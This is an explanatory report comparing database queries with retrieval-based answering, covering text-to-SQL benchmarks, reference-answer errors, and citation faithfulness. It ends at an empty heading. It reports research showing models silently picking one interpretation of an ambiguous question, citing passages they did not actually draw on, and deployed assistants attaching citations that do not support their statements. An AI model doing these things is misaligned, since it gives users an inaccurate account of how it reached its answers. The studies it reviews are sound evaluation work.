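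ESQ-Bench's main example compares a total with and without an instruction to count empty cells as zero. The two sums agree unless every cell is empty, because adding zeros changes nothing. An average would have been a better test, because the same instruction changes the average on the `sites` table from 100 to 75. ESQ-Bench is good evidence of how often queries run and return wrong rows, but it doesn't yet show how often results match by accident.

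### Choices the user never hears about

Some questions have more than one right query. Suppose one film rents for $6 for two days and another for $6 for six days, and someone asks for the average rental price per day. The daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2.00. Dividing the average price, $6, by the average duration, four days, gives $1.50. The wording fits both calculations, so a system that returns either number without comment has chosen an interpretation for the user.

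Such choices can change the answer substantially. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, cite an influential study which found that economies with high public debt shrank by 0.1% a year. The study first averaged growth within each country, so a country with a single high-debt year counted as much as one with many. With corrected data and every year counted equally, the same economies grew by 2.2% a year.

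Xu and colleagues built SpecBridge to test whether models report choices of this kind. Each item has three requests that differ in one phrase. For the films, one request asks for the average of each film's daily price, another asks for the average price divided by the average duration, and the third asks only for the "average rental price per day". A model that answers both precise requests correctly can evidently compute both numbers, so if it returns only one for the third request, it has failed to report the choice.

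The test uses real databases from existing benchmarks, and its kinds of choice come from questions that models got wrong on those benchmarks. Software and two reviewer models checked the items, and 307 passed. Without seeing any results, two of the researchers then kept the 204 items that a reasonable analyst could interpret either way. Running the SQL determines whether an answer is right, and a judge model checks only whether the explanation mentions the choice.

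The four models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Their prompt included instructions to state any important assumption and to supply SQL for other interpretations. They answered 80% to 98% of the precise requests correctly. On open requests where the model had answered both precise versions correctly, Sonnet returned both results 58% of the time, Sol 48%, Haiku 31% and Luna 15%. Across all items, the models mentioned in words that there was a choice only 38% to 70% of the time.

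The models did worst on ties. If two rows share the highest value, a query that keeps only one row drops the other, and no model returned both versions for more than one of the 22 tie items. False alarms don't seem to be a concern, since each model wrongly called the choice open at most once in 204 precise requests.

Claude models wrote and reviewed the items and judged the explanations, which might have favoured Claude in these results, but Xu and colleagues repeated those steps with GPT-6 Sol and found no such advantage. Leaving out the human review lowers the range to between 11% and 48%, so the review didn't create the gap. More importantly, every item contains a choice that changes the answer, so the test can't measure how common such choices are in real questions. For a rough idea, Xu and colleagues checked BIRD's development set, which developers use for their own testing, and found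 that about one in ten questions has a different answer under another interpretation.

The problem may be fairly easy to reduce. Xu and colleagues had the model first decide whether a request was open to more than one interpretation, then answer each interpretation in a separate call. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of open requests for which the model returned every interpretation by 63 percentage points, and it did not make answers to precise requests worse.

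### How accurate text-to-SQL is now

Published scores have risen fast. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* is a benchmark of 632 tasks on company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. When it came out in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.1% of the tasks and GPT-4o solved 10.1%. Khoeurn and colleagues report that by February 2026 an agent called QUVI with Gemini 3 Pro had reached 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions.

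Scores on BIRD have risen more slowly. The leaderboard on the project's page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, had a best score of 71.83% in July 2024, compared with 92.96% for a group of data engineers and students. In November 2025, Google reported 76.13% on a separate track for single models (Pourreza and Kubik, *A new top score*). According to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, Google's next system reached 80.04% in June 2026, while two general models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 73% and 71%. Scores also vary widely with question difficulty. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a smaller model that writes its query in one pass, scores 68% overall on BIRD's hidden test set, with 77% on the simple questions and 44% on the challenging ones.

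Systems now score higher on Spider 2.0 than on BIRD, even though Spider 2.0 has larger databases. One likely reason is that XLANG Lab published the Spider 2.0 answers in December 2024 so that developers could test their own systems, whereas BIRD's test answers remain secret. A developer who can see the answers can keep adjusting a system until its output matches them.

In the SpecBridge study, four models correctly answered 49% to 74% of the BIRD questions that Xu and colleagues had set aside. When Xu and colleagues replaced each question with an exact description of the reference query in words, covering every filter, join, formula and output column, the models got 96% to 100% right. The description also reveals much of the query's structure, so the comparison exaggerates how much ambiguity alone lowers accuracy. But it does show that these models can nearly always write the SQL when they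 are given an exact description of what to compute.

These queries mostly go wrong on details the question left out, such as which columns to display, which column a phrase refers to, or what extra conditions apply. Some of these errors are harmless, such as returning a school's name when the reference answer has its number. Many of the others would be just as hard to avoid for a human analyst who couldn't ask a follow-up question.

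### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these scores measure agreement with reference queries written by people, who make the same mistakes as models. Jin and Zhu checked 498 questions from BIRD's development set and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference SQL was public. An AI agent queried the databases and flagged suspicious cases, and human experts made every final decision. They found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD questions and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions.

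The errors arose most often because annotators misunderstood the data or the schema, and others came from a lack of background knowledge. The query for a BIRD question about enrolment in grades 1 through 12 uses a column that includes kindergarten. A Spider query for the weather near a point passes the latitude where the function expects the longitude. In four other Spider queries, the date range ends at midnight at the start of its last day, so it omits that whole day.

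The rates overstate how many reference answers are wrong, because Jin and Zhu also count a question as faulty if it is ambiguous or doesn't specify the format of the answer, and a flawed query can still return the right rows. XLANG Lab revised the Spider reference queries in October 2025, after the version Jin and Zhu audited, so some of the errors may be gone.

Jin and Zhu corrected the 48 questions with errors in the random sample of 100 from BIRD, then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected samples to see how much the errors mattered. Scores rose for 12 systems and fell for four. One system, CHESS, went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader dropped to seventh. In several cases, CHESS had correctly counted distinct items where the original reference query had counted duplicates.

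The original ranking on the sample correlated strongly with the ranking on the full development set (0.85), but the corrected ranking correlated only weakly with it (0.32). With 100 questions, chance could explain a difference of a few points between two systems and some of the reshuffling, but a jump of 19 points is harder to explain that way.

Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They tested four models on 79 BIRD questions that had another valid interpretation with a different answer. The models got 25% right when scored against the reference alone and 57% when either interpretation was accepted.

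For "Who is the tallest superhero?", the reference query returns one hero, although two are tied. BIRD announced in July 2023 that it would accept answers with or without ties, so its scoring may be more lenient here than a comparison with the reference. Other reference queries are hard to defend as interpretations of the question. One question asks how many people with a normal level of a liver enzyme are male. The reference query counts lab records and returns 1,924, while the models' alternative counts patients and returns 45. Jin and Zhu would presumably call the 1,924 an error in the benchmark.

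Benchmark scores can be too low or too high. Many answers marked as failures are correct, so BIRD scores underestimate most systems. But a system can also earn points by copying the annotators' habits. Jin and Zhu audited Spider 2.0-Snow and found seven questions where an answer was accepted only if the query removed quotation marks, a step the questions never mentioned. A system that gets these questions right has learned about the benchmark rather than its users. Testing on several databases doesn't solve this, because answers must still match the reference even when it is flawed.

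Someone choosing a system will probably learn more from testing it on a small set of questions about their own data, with answers they have checked, than from a leaderboard.

### Is a wrong query a hallucination?

If the model leaves out the region filter and the system replies, "Sites in the North averaged 118 visits," some researchers would call this a hallucination. BIRD's page links to a 2024 paper with "Mitigating Hallucinations in Text-to-SQL Generation" in its title, and Mishra and colleagues call invented table and column names "identifier hallucination."

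The argument for using the word is that the sentence is false and nothing in the table supports it. Having a database do the arithmetic doesn't help a manager who acts on the sentence.

On the other hand, nobody invented the 118. It is the average of every recorded figure in the table, and anyone can recompute it, so a hallucination check that looks for made-up values would pass it. The people who wrote the faulty reference queries made the same kinds of mistake, and it would be strange to say that they hallucinated when they used a column that includes kindergarten. The word "hallucination" fits unreported choices worst of all, because the $1.50 per day is a correct answer to one interpretation of the question, even if the user had the other in mind.

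Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge the number or the sentence that reports it. The number follows from the query and the data, but the sentence presents it as the answer to a different question, and only that link is unsupported. It seems clearer to call a dropped filter a mistranslation and keep "hallucination" for things the model made up, such as a column that doesn't exist, a misremembered exchange rate or a Wikidata ID that belongs to something else. Some of these also produce no error message, because a query with the wrong Wikidata ID still runs.

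Users can sometimes spot a mistranslated question from the label on the result, if the system builds that label from the query that ran. If a user asks about average visits in the North but the query covers all sites, a label copied from the question reads "Average visits, North: 118", which is false but looks fine. A label built from the query reads "Average visits, all sites: 118", which is true and gives the user a chance to notice the error.

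## How answers drawn from retrieved evidence go wrong

When a language model writes an answer from retrieved evidence, the system has no query from which to build an accurate label. The closest substitute is a list of the rows or facts the model received. Readers can use this list to check what the model was given, but not to find rows that the retrieval step missed or to confirm that the model relied on the ones it received.

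### One question, step by step

The system first turns the table into text. Alder's row might become "site: Alder; region: North; kind: clinic; visits: 140". Cedar's row has an empty cell, which the conversion program has to handle. If it writes "visits: not recorded", the model can leave Cedar out, as SQL does. If it writes "visits: 0", the missing figure looks like a real one. If it drops incomplete rows, nothing in the evidence indicates that Cedar exists.

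Converting a knowledge graph to text can also lose the names of relations. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, wrote the same Wikidata facts in seven formats and gave them to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On questions that needed a single fact, the best and worst formats differed by 0.234 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit. This gap tracked whether a format included the relation's name ("country") or only its number (P17). On questions that needed three facts, the gap shrank to 0.036.

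Text also has an order, which a graph doesn't. Canedo found that the order of the facts made no measurable difference, even with 200 of them. Small models may be less robust. Vajda (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, reports that a model trained to find facts in a flattened graph lost its accuracy as the input grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). Vajda mostly used a one-billion-parameter model, far smaller than Canedo's.

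Next, an encoder scores each row by its resemblance to the question, and the system keeps the highest-scoring rows, up to a limit the designer sets. This step doesn't check whether a row's region is North. Elm's row has the same layout as Alder's and differs in only a few words, so it may score nearly as well. If the limit is two and the system keeps Alder and Birch, the model averages 140 and 100 and reports 120.

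The numbers behind that answer are real, and if the system attaches citations, they lead to the two rows that contain them. The answer is wrong because Dale's 60 is missing, and neither retrieved row shows that the North has other sites. If the system had retrieved the rows for Alder and Dale, the model would have reported 100 and been right by luck. Raising the limit to ten rows fixes this example, but a region with forty sites would need a higher limit, and you can't tell from the question how many rows are enough. A query avoids the problem because `WHERE` tests every row in the table.

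Whether 120 is a faithful answer depends on the sentence it appears in. The two rows support "Alder and Birch averaged 120 visits" but not "Sites in the North averaged 120 visits", which also assumes that no other site in the North has a figure. A strict checker should reject the second sentence, but one that only looks for the numbers in the evidence and redoes the division would accept it. A program could show how many of the sites the evidence covers by adding "2 of 4 sites in the North" to it, although counting the four sites takes a query.

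### Facts that never reach the model

In a graph, the needed fact may lie several steps from anything the question mentions. *HiddenPathQA* (2026), a benchmark for such cases, gives the example "Which condition could Andrew have due to family history?" The answer requires following the relation "father" twice, but the question never mentions a father. A system that explores one step at a time may pick "father" first, because it resembles "family history". At the next step, medical relations such as "cause of death" look more relevant than a second "father", so the system follows the wrong relation. *HiddenPathQA* argues that a stronger model won't help as long as it judges each step separately, and recommends looking at all the facts around Andrew together.

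A system that explores a graph step by step also discards most of it. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. The graph lists 97 winners. A system that keeps only the three most promising entities at each step discards 94 of them, and so misses every director who worked only with those 94. The system can also lack any basis for choosing, because some entities in Freebase have no readable name. Adrien Brody, for example, may appear only as `m.0f4vbz`.

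Canedo tested how irrelevant and missing facts affect answers. For each of 125 questions, Canedo used the reference query to find the facts that lead to the answer, then added facts about nearby entities to bring the total to 50. Replacing all the added facts with facts from an unrelated question changed the score by only 0.003. When the models had instructions to use only the supplied facts, replacing all 50, including those that lead to the answer, cut the score from 0.579 to 0.005. At this scale, retrieving too much is therefore much better than retrieving too little. On average, 23 of the 50 facts led to the answer, so the test doesn't show how models handle a single useful fact among thousands of useless ones.

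Even this carefully built evidence was often incomplete. It contained the full answer for only 16 of the 43 harder questions, which have 7.7 correct answers each on average, and long lists are easy to cut short. Evidence that lists only four of eight names has the same defect as the average of 120, because nothing in it shows that more names exist. Benchmarks that score only the final answer can't distinguish such failures from misreading the evidence. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) also scores the retrieved facts by comparing them with the facts each question needs.

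### Arithmetic in the answer

Even if the retriever returns every row, the model still has to calculate the average as it writes. That is easy with four rows, but the risk grows with the number of rows, because one slip anywhere spoils the total. If a model misreads or skips each row with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets through $n$ rows without a slip with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

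If a model makes an average of one error per 10,000 rows, and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of processing 1,000 rows without an error and a 37% chance of processing 10,000 without one. These rates are only an illustration. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and some models make far fewer than others.

Long tables also have to fit into the model's input. In Canedo's most compact format, 50 facts took 644 tokens, or about 13 per fact. An average over 100,000 sites requires two facts per site, its region and its visits, which would take about 2.6 million tokens at that rate. A model can avoid reading all these facts by writing a query instead.

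### When the model answers from memory

A language model may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the retrieved evidence. If Alder were a famous hospital whose older figures were widely published online, a model might give last year's number even when the retrieved row contained this year's. The model would have no such number to recall for an obscure clinic in a private database.

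Canedo's experiment gives an idea of how much models use memory, at least on public facts:

| Evidence supplied | Told to use only the supplied facts | Free to use other knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts for this question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Facts for another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | 0.299 |

Models given facts unrelated to the question still scored 0.231, and their right answers must have come from memory. They scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without evidence and 0.006 on questions they couldn't. Someone who tested this system on famous people and places could easily credit the retriever with answers that came from the models' memory, then find that the system fails on the company's own data.

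The instruction to use only the supplied facts seems to work well. When no facts were supplied, it cut the score from 0.299 to 0.035, though the two prompts also differed in other wording. Canedo could not determine how much the instruction hurts performance when the evidence is good, because it also changed the format of the answers, which affected the scores. The six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, now have successors.

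Retrieved text can also override a model's memory. Canedo cites earlier work in which this happened about 60% of the time. Designers want this when the text is right. But if a clerk has mistyped Birch's figure, the error will probably go straight into the answer, as it would with a query. Canedo's own test doesn't show how often memory prevails when the two directly conflict, because the wrong facts were about other subjects and didn't contradict the right answer.

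A system can also rely on the model's memory for a single step. In the Oscar question, it might find the directors in the graph and then let the model decide which are American. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly takes the British director Tom Hooper for an American. To measure this reliance, they score each answer 1 if it comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model chooses among candidates from the graph, and 0 if the model answers from memory. With GPT-4.1 mini, a method called Think-on-Graph averaged 0.303 on a benchmark of complex questions. This means that between 39% and 70% of its answers came from memory alone, depending on how many scored 0.5.

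Liu and colleagues' own method averaged 0.691 on the same questions, largely because it runs a SPARQL query for the final answer. The result therefore supports using queries as much as it supports better retrieval. They also multiply the average by the F1 score to get a single measure of faithful accuracy, but this measure can be misleading. If half of a system's answers came from the graph and were wrong, and the other half came from memory and were right, the system would score 0.25 even though none of its answers was both right and grounded in the graph.

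### Conclusions that don't follow

A model can use the right facts and still draw a conclusion they don't support. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), separates these "logic-based" hallucinations from those that come from missing or misused knowledge. For example, a model given the health authority's data might see that Cedar has no figure and write that it had no visits.

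A subtler error is to draw a false answer from facts that are true and correctly cited. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with the question of who Alice's child is. The graph contains the facts that Alice is married to Bob and that Bob is Charlie's father, and the example concludes that Charlie is Alice's child. But Charlie could be Bob's son from an earlier marriage.

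Automatic checks that compare wording are poor at finding such errors. "Alder had more visits than Birch" and "Birch had more visits than Alder" contain the same words, but only one follows from the table. Nasir and colleagues describe a recurring difficulty for systems that retrieve from graphs: the answer may not follow from the retrieved facts, and measures of text overlap don't detect whether it does.

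### Supported by a source, or taken from it

Many systems add citations so that readers can check an answer. A citation of Birch's row would support the sentence "Birch had 100 visits". A citation of Alder's row would be relevant, since that row concerns visits in the North, but it wouldn't support the sentence. Even if the model cites Birch's row, readers can't tell from the sentence and the row whether it took the 100 from there. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it a "critical, unverified assumption" that a model used the source it cites.

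Wallat and colleagues tested that assumption on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They had it answer real search questions from five retrieved passages, then added short cited phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of other passages and repeated the questions. A phrase without context doesn't support an answer, so a citation of the altered passage suggests that the model produced its answer first and then matched it to a passage with the same words. With the phrase added, the model cited randomly chosen passages in 12% of cases, passages it had marked as relevant but not cited in 57%, and passages it had cited for something else in 55%.

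The 57% therefore applies to one 2024 model under the conditions most likely to produce such citations, not to ordinary citations. The test may also count cases where the model cited the passage because it read the added phrase there, rather than answering from memory. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. A reproduction, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), adds a control that it describes as missing from the original.

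More recent estimates are lower. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested five sizes of one model family and a second family for comparison. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could carry a citation came from the model's memory rather than the retrieved text. The most conservative version of the test, run on two models, gave 4.6% and 8.5%. Within a family, the share rose with model size.

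Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect these claims with the standard check, a classifier that judges whether the cited passage implies the sentence. The classifier did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the passage does imply the sentence. Their own detector isn't accurate enough to act on either, because it detects what a model had in memory rather than what it used to answer.

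If Birch's row contains the number 100, a model can answer correctly by reading the row or by remembering the figure. Which one it did seems not to matter for a single sentence that someone actually checks, but it matters when the data change. If the authority corrects Birch's figure to 130, a model that reads the row will report 130, while a model that writes from memory may still report 100. Tests on the old data would have found no error in either model.

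### How often deployed assistants support what they cite

Checking whether a source supports an answer is easier than checking whether the system used that source, and several groups have checked support in commercial products. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine configurations of public assistants on 303 questions in August 2025. It split each answer into statements and used GPT-5 to judge whether each listed source supported each statement. The questions were about debates and specialist subjects, and the sources were web pages, so the results apply only loosely to databases.

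| Assistant | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The highest figures in the middle column may be unreliable. An average Perplexity answer had about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement. If 58% of those citations were good, each answer had about three supported statements, yet the 97.5% figure means that almost none of the statements judged relevant were supported. Either nearly all the good citations were attached to irrelevant statements or one of the measurements is wrong. The judge also agreed only moderately with people, with a correlation of 0.62 on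 100 cases, and about 15% of the web pages could not be read and were left out of the calculation.

The figure for GPT-5's deep research mode looks more reliable because a separate benchmark produced a similar result. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that this benchmark found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's research product and 94% for Claude with web search. It also reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by commercial systems are made up. Made-up citations are easy to prevent with a database, because a program can look up every cited row and reject an answer if a row doesn't exist.

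### Paths through a graph as explanations

Some knowledge graph systems show the reader a chain of facts leading from the question to the answer. Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) is an influential example. A language model first proposes sequences of relations, such as from a championship to the winning team and from the team to its stadium. A program follows those relations in Freebase and returns every chain of facts that matches. The model then reads the chains and writes the answer, with the chain it used as the explanation.

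When asked for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, RoG retrieves two chains. Both follow the same relations, from the 1946 World Series to the St. Louis Cardinals and then to the team's stadium. One ends at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium, which the team uses for spring training. The model answers Busch Stadium, the reference answer, and presents the first chain as its reason. But nothing in the chains favours one stadium over the other, so the explanation leaves out whatever decided the choice, probably the model's general knowledge of baseball.

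Luo and colleagues tested whether the chains matter on average. On WebQSP, a benchmark of fairly simple questions, RoG scored 70.8 out of 100 with its own chains, 49.7 with none and 35.2 with random ones. The chains clearly influence the answers, but the model, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Freebase, could answer many questions without them. For those questions, a correct chain next to a correct answer is weak evidence that the chain led to the answer.

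Luo and colleagues use "faithful" in their paper's title in a different sense, which they measure by whether the retrieved chains reach the right answer. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a successor by much the same team, uses yet another definition, under which a chain is faithful if it exists in the graph. At each step, its method blocks any word that would not continue a real chain. This guarantees the result that, among the questions the method answers correctly, 100% of the chains are faithful in this sense.

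With the block switched off, the share of right answers on a benchmark of complex questions barely changed, but only 48.1% of those right answers came with a chain that existed in the graph. When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, for example, the model produced a chain that gave his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered Mobile, Alabama. With the block on, the chain correctly ends in Mobile, but the answer is the same, so the model evidently didn't need the chain to reach it.

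The block doesn't cover the last step either, in which a second, general-purpose model reads up to ten chains with their proposed answers and writes the final reply without any restriction. A real chain can also fail to establish the answer. For "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?", the method goes from Ferguson to his son Thomas and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but the chain shows only that she is the mother of his child, which could also be true of a former partner.

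A better test is to change the chain and see what happens to the answer. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes entities, relations or whole sections of a chain from the evidence and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the missing piece had some influence, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may have used the chain the first time and relied on memory the second. Replacing a fact with a false one is more informative. If the evidence put the Cardinals in an invented stadium and the model still answered Busch Stadium, the name must have come from somewhere else. Wallat and colleagues propose a similar condition for citations, in which a change to the cited information should change the statement or lead the model to use other evidence.

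### How far accurate copying helps

Strong models seem to copy retrieved evidence fairly reliably, which is a point in favor of using it. In Canedo's experiment, about 91% of the facts that models cited matched facts they had received, and the share fell only to 89% when half the evidence was irrelevant. Some of the mismatches may just be rewording that the matching program missed.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three open-source research systems. Each system passes information through a series of components, and the researchers checked sampled sentences from each component against that component's input. The components that summarised a single document did best. In one system, GPT-5 nano, a small model, made mistakes in 0.9% of these sentences. In another, an open model with 20 billion parameters made mistakes in 14.9%. A component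 that summarised all the documents from a search at once made mistakes in 62% of its sentences.

Some of that difference comes from the systems using different models, and a missing citation counts as a mistake even if the sentence is true. The judge, GPT-5 mini, matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences. Still, combining sources looks much riskier than copying from one. Hirsch and colleagues improved citations somewhat by telling the report-writing component to avoid uncited information and by giving it original excerpts instead of another model's notes. For a database, the equivalent of original excerpts would be the rows themselves rather than a summary of them.

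Neither study tested numbers in table rows, but a lookup such as Alder's visits resembles the easy case, because the model only has to copy 140 once it has the right row. The model's average for the North, 120, was wrong even though it copied and averaged 140 and 100 correctly, so better copying would not fix the error.

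## Which questions each method can answer

The system that reported 120 for the North would have been right if asked only for Alder's visits, because that answer needs only one row. The kind of question therefore affects both how often each method is right and its coverage, the share of users' questions it can answer at all.

### Seven kinds of question

The examples here use the health authority's data, including the imaginary lists of managers and inspections.

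| Kind of question | Example | Running a query | Reading retrieved evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup | How many visits did Alder have? | Works if a column holds the fact | Works if the retriever finds the row |
| Total or ranking | Which site had the most visits? | Works, because the engine reads every row | Fails if a row that matters is missing |
| Join | Which managers have a clinic in their region? | Works if the tables use the same names or codes | Needs the matching rows from both tables |
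| Negation | Which sites had no inspection? | Works if the list of inspections is complete | Weak, because an inspection that never happened leaves no row to find |
| No named entity | Which sites were busier than their region's average? | Works, because conditions pick out the rows | Weak, because the wording points to no particular row |
| Fact in free text | Which sites closed early for lack of staff? | Weak, because it mostly matches exact words | Works if a few passages are enough |
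| Judgement | Which site should the authority close? | Supplies figures but no verdict | Supplies a verdict that the evidence may not support |

Totals, rankings and questions without a named entity are hard for retrieval for much the same reason. A similarity search has to choose rows before the calculation that shows which rows matter. The question about busy sites names no site or region, so it gives an encoder little basis for ranking Elm's row, which belongs in the answer, above Fern's, which doesn't.

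Joins are straightforward for a query as long as the tables use the same names. If Birch appears in the list of inspections as "Birch Road Health Centre", a join on the name finds no match, though a reader would probably see that both names mean the same place. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) lists such "semantic joins" among the tasks that are difficult to express in standard SQL and better suited to language models. *Efficient Dense Vector Search within Knowledge Graph Content Embeddings* (2026) points out that standard SPARQL also has no operator for ranking by resemblance, but that a similarity search on its own can return items that don't meet the question's conditions.

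Coverage also depends on the language a model writes in. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) gave models 145 questions about real-world data and had them write either SQL or Python. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.241 with SQL and 0.545 with Python, and GPT-4o scored 0.145 and 0.303. A program computes the answer in both cases, so the gap doesn't show that reading evidence works better than running a query. Syntax errors and wrong columns were more common in the SQL, which suggests that a model's skill in a language can matter as much as what the language can express.

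### Lists of unknown length

In the clearest recent comparison, *Graphs RAG at Scale*, Tadayon and Gupta (2026) tested three systems on about 200 questions, using the same data on 1,104 investment funds. The first translates the question into Cypher, a query language for graphs whose nodes carry properties. The second selects relevant funds and relations, fetches the matching facts with SPARQL and has a model answer from them. The third turns the facts into sentences and retrieves passages by similarity. A complete and correct answer earned one point, and a correct but incomplete one earned half.

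| Kind of question (maximum score) | Cypher query | Facts fetched with SPARQL | Similarity search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching and listing (100) | 93 | 80 | 38.5 |
| Comparing funds (45) | 41 | 41 | 35 |
| Details of a fund (45) | 43.5 | 43.5 | 34.5 |
| Other (10) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All (200) | 185.5 | 172.5 | 116 |

The similarity system did worst on questions that ask for a list, such as "List all funds managed by this person". Nobody knows in advance how many passages the system should retrieve for these questions, and raising the limit also brings in irrelevant text. Of its answers to them, 31 were accurate but incomplete. The system did better on questions about a single fund, though it sometimes confused similar codes, such as CGCP and CGCB.

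The system in the middle column still has a language model write the answer from evidence, but it chooses that evidence with a query. Its listing score is about twice that of the similarity search, so most of the loss seems to come from fetching the evidence rather than reading it.

Tadayon and Gupta work for the company whose funds the questions cover, and they designed the Cypher graph carefully for this kind of question. Half of the questions involved searching and listing, so users who mostly ask for details would see a smaller gap. The Cypher system made mistakes too, mainly by choosing the wrong label or property for a type of fund.

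*NGDBench* (2026) found the same weakness when it tested three retrieval systems on graph data. Even the best had an F1 below 0.25 on questions that needed no totals. The paper attributes the difficulty with long paths and totals to the limited number of items that such systems read. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) reports that counts can also fall far below the true total. For example, a system that reads ten rows, one per site, can count at most ten sites.

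### The same facts as columns and as prose

Much of what organisations know is in notes, comments and descriptions, which are harder to query. Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, measured the effect of this. Their benchmark, RePairTQA, has about 1,600 questions from three existing collections, each with two versions of its tables. One version is clean, and in the other a program has moved the contents of several columns into a single column of sentences. For the health authority, the `region` and `visits` columns might be removed, and Alder's row would instead contain the sentence "This site in the North recorded 140 visits." The table would hold the same facts, but `AVG(visits)` would fail because there would be no `visits` column.

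Zhang and colleagues compared systems that write SQL, models that read the tables and answer directly, and hybrids that use both:

| System | Clean tables | Tables partly in prose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model writing SQL | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| XiYan, which writes several SQL queries and picks one | 69.6% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o, reading | 45.4% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reading | 38.2% | 36.7% |
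| H-STAR, a hybrid | 49.5% | 47.1% |
| Weaver, a hybrid | 62.2% | 57.7% |

The SQL systems have a large lead on clean tables but lose it when some columns become prose. When asked for the ten suppliers with the highest account balances, they answered correctly if the balance had its own column, but if it was inside a description, their queries failed or returned the wrong suppliers. The change hardly affected the systems that read retrieved evidence, since they treat both table cells and sentences as text. Weaver, one of the two hybrids, scored highest on the partly prose tables. However, the detailed results include no questions across several tables for either hybrid, so their averages may not be strictly comparable with the others.

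GPT-4o also graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's in 96 of 100 sampled cases. Some of the questions come from BIRD, whose reference answers contain many errors, so the absolute scores are less certain than the drop from one format to the other.

The readers also had the advantage of receiving whole tables, which they would lack in most deployed systems. Zhang and colleagues used only tables that fit into a model's input, so nothing could go missing in retrieval, and these scores don't reflect the kind of error that produced the 120.

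A fourth model that read the tables, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more accurate on average than the other three and changes the picture for small tables. Here "short" means under 100 rows, and all the results are for the version without added prose:

| Questions | Number | A model writing SQL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short table, lookup | 95 | 87.4% | 92.6% |
| Short table, several steps | 435 | 74.8% | 76.6% |
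| Short tables, join | 427 | 83.4% | 82.4% |
| Long table, lookup | 78 | 64.1% | 60.8% |
| Long table, several steps | 258 | 62.6% | 41.3% |
| Long tables, join | 166 | 71.7% | 35.5% |
| Short table, incomplete headers, lookup | 169 | 24.3% | 81.1% |

On short tables, reading was about as accurate as SQL, even for joins and calculations. On long tables, it was much less accurate, except for lookups. Weighted by the number of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages about 69% on clean tables, level with the SQL systems, and about 64% on partly prose tables, above Weaver. XiYan ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and the other SQL system probably did too, so these scores don't compare the methods on equally strong models. Gemini 2.5 Pro now has stronger successors, which may do better on long tables.

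The last row has the largest gap. Its questions use real web tables with missing or unclear headers. These tables also differ from the others in other ways, but they resemble the spreadsheets that many offices rely on. In one table of taxi fares, the rest-day fare for 17:00 to 20:00 was blank because the weekday fare of 7 yuan also applied. The readers worked this out from the layout, but the SQL systems and hybrids didn't. The SQL system did better on a long table of users. When asked for the ID of the youngest user, it found the lowest age in a list of hundreds, while the readers returned arbitrary IDs.

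Prose can be queried if it is first converted into a table. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) does this and answers questions with SQL. On one collection of documents, the method scored 0.750 when it was given the right schema and 0.230 when it had to infer one. Even a good schema covers only what its designer expected people to ask. If the table has a column for closing times but none for the reasons, no query can find the sites that closed early for lack of staff.

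### What an empty result means

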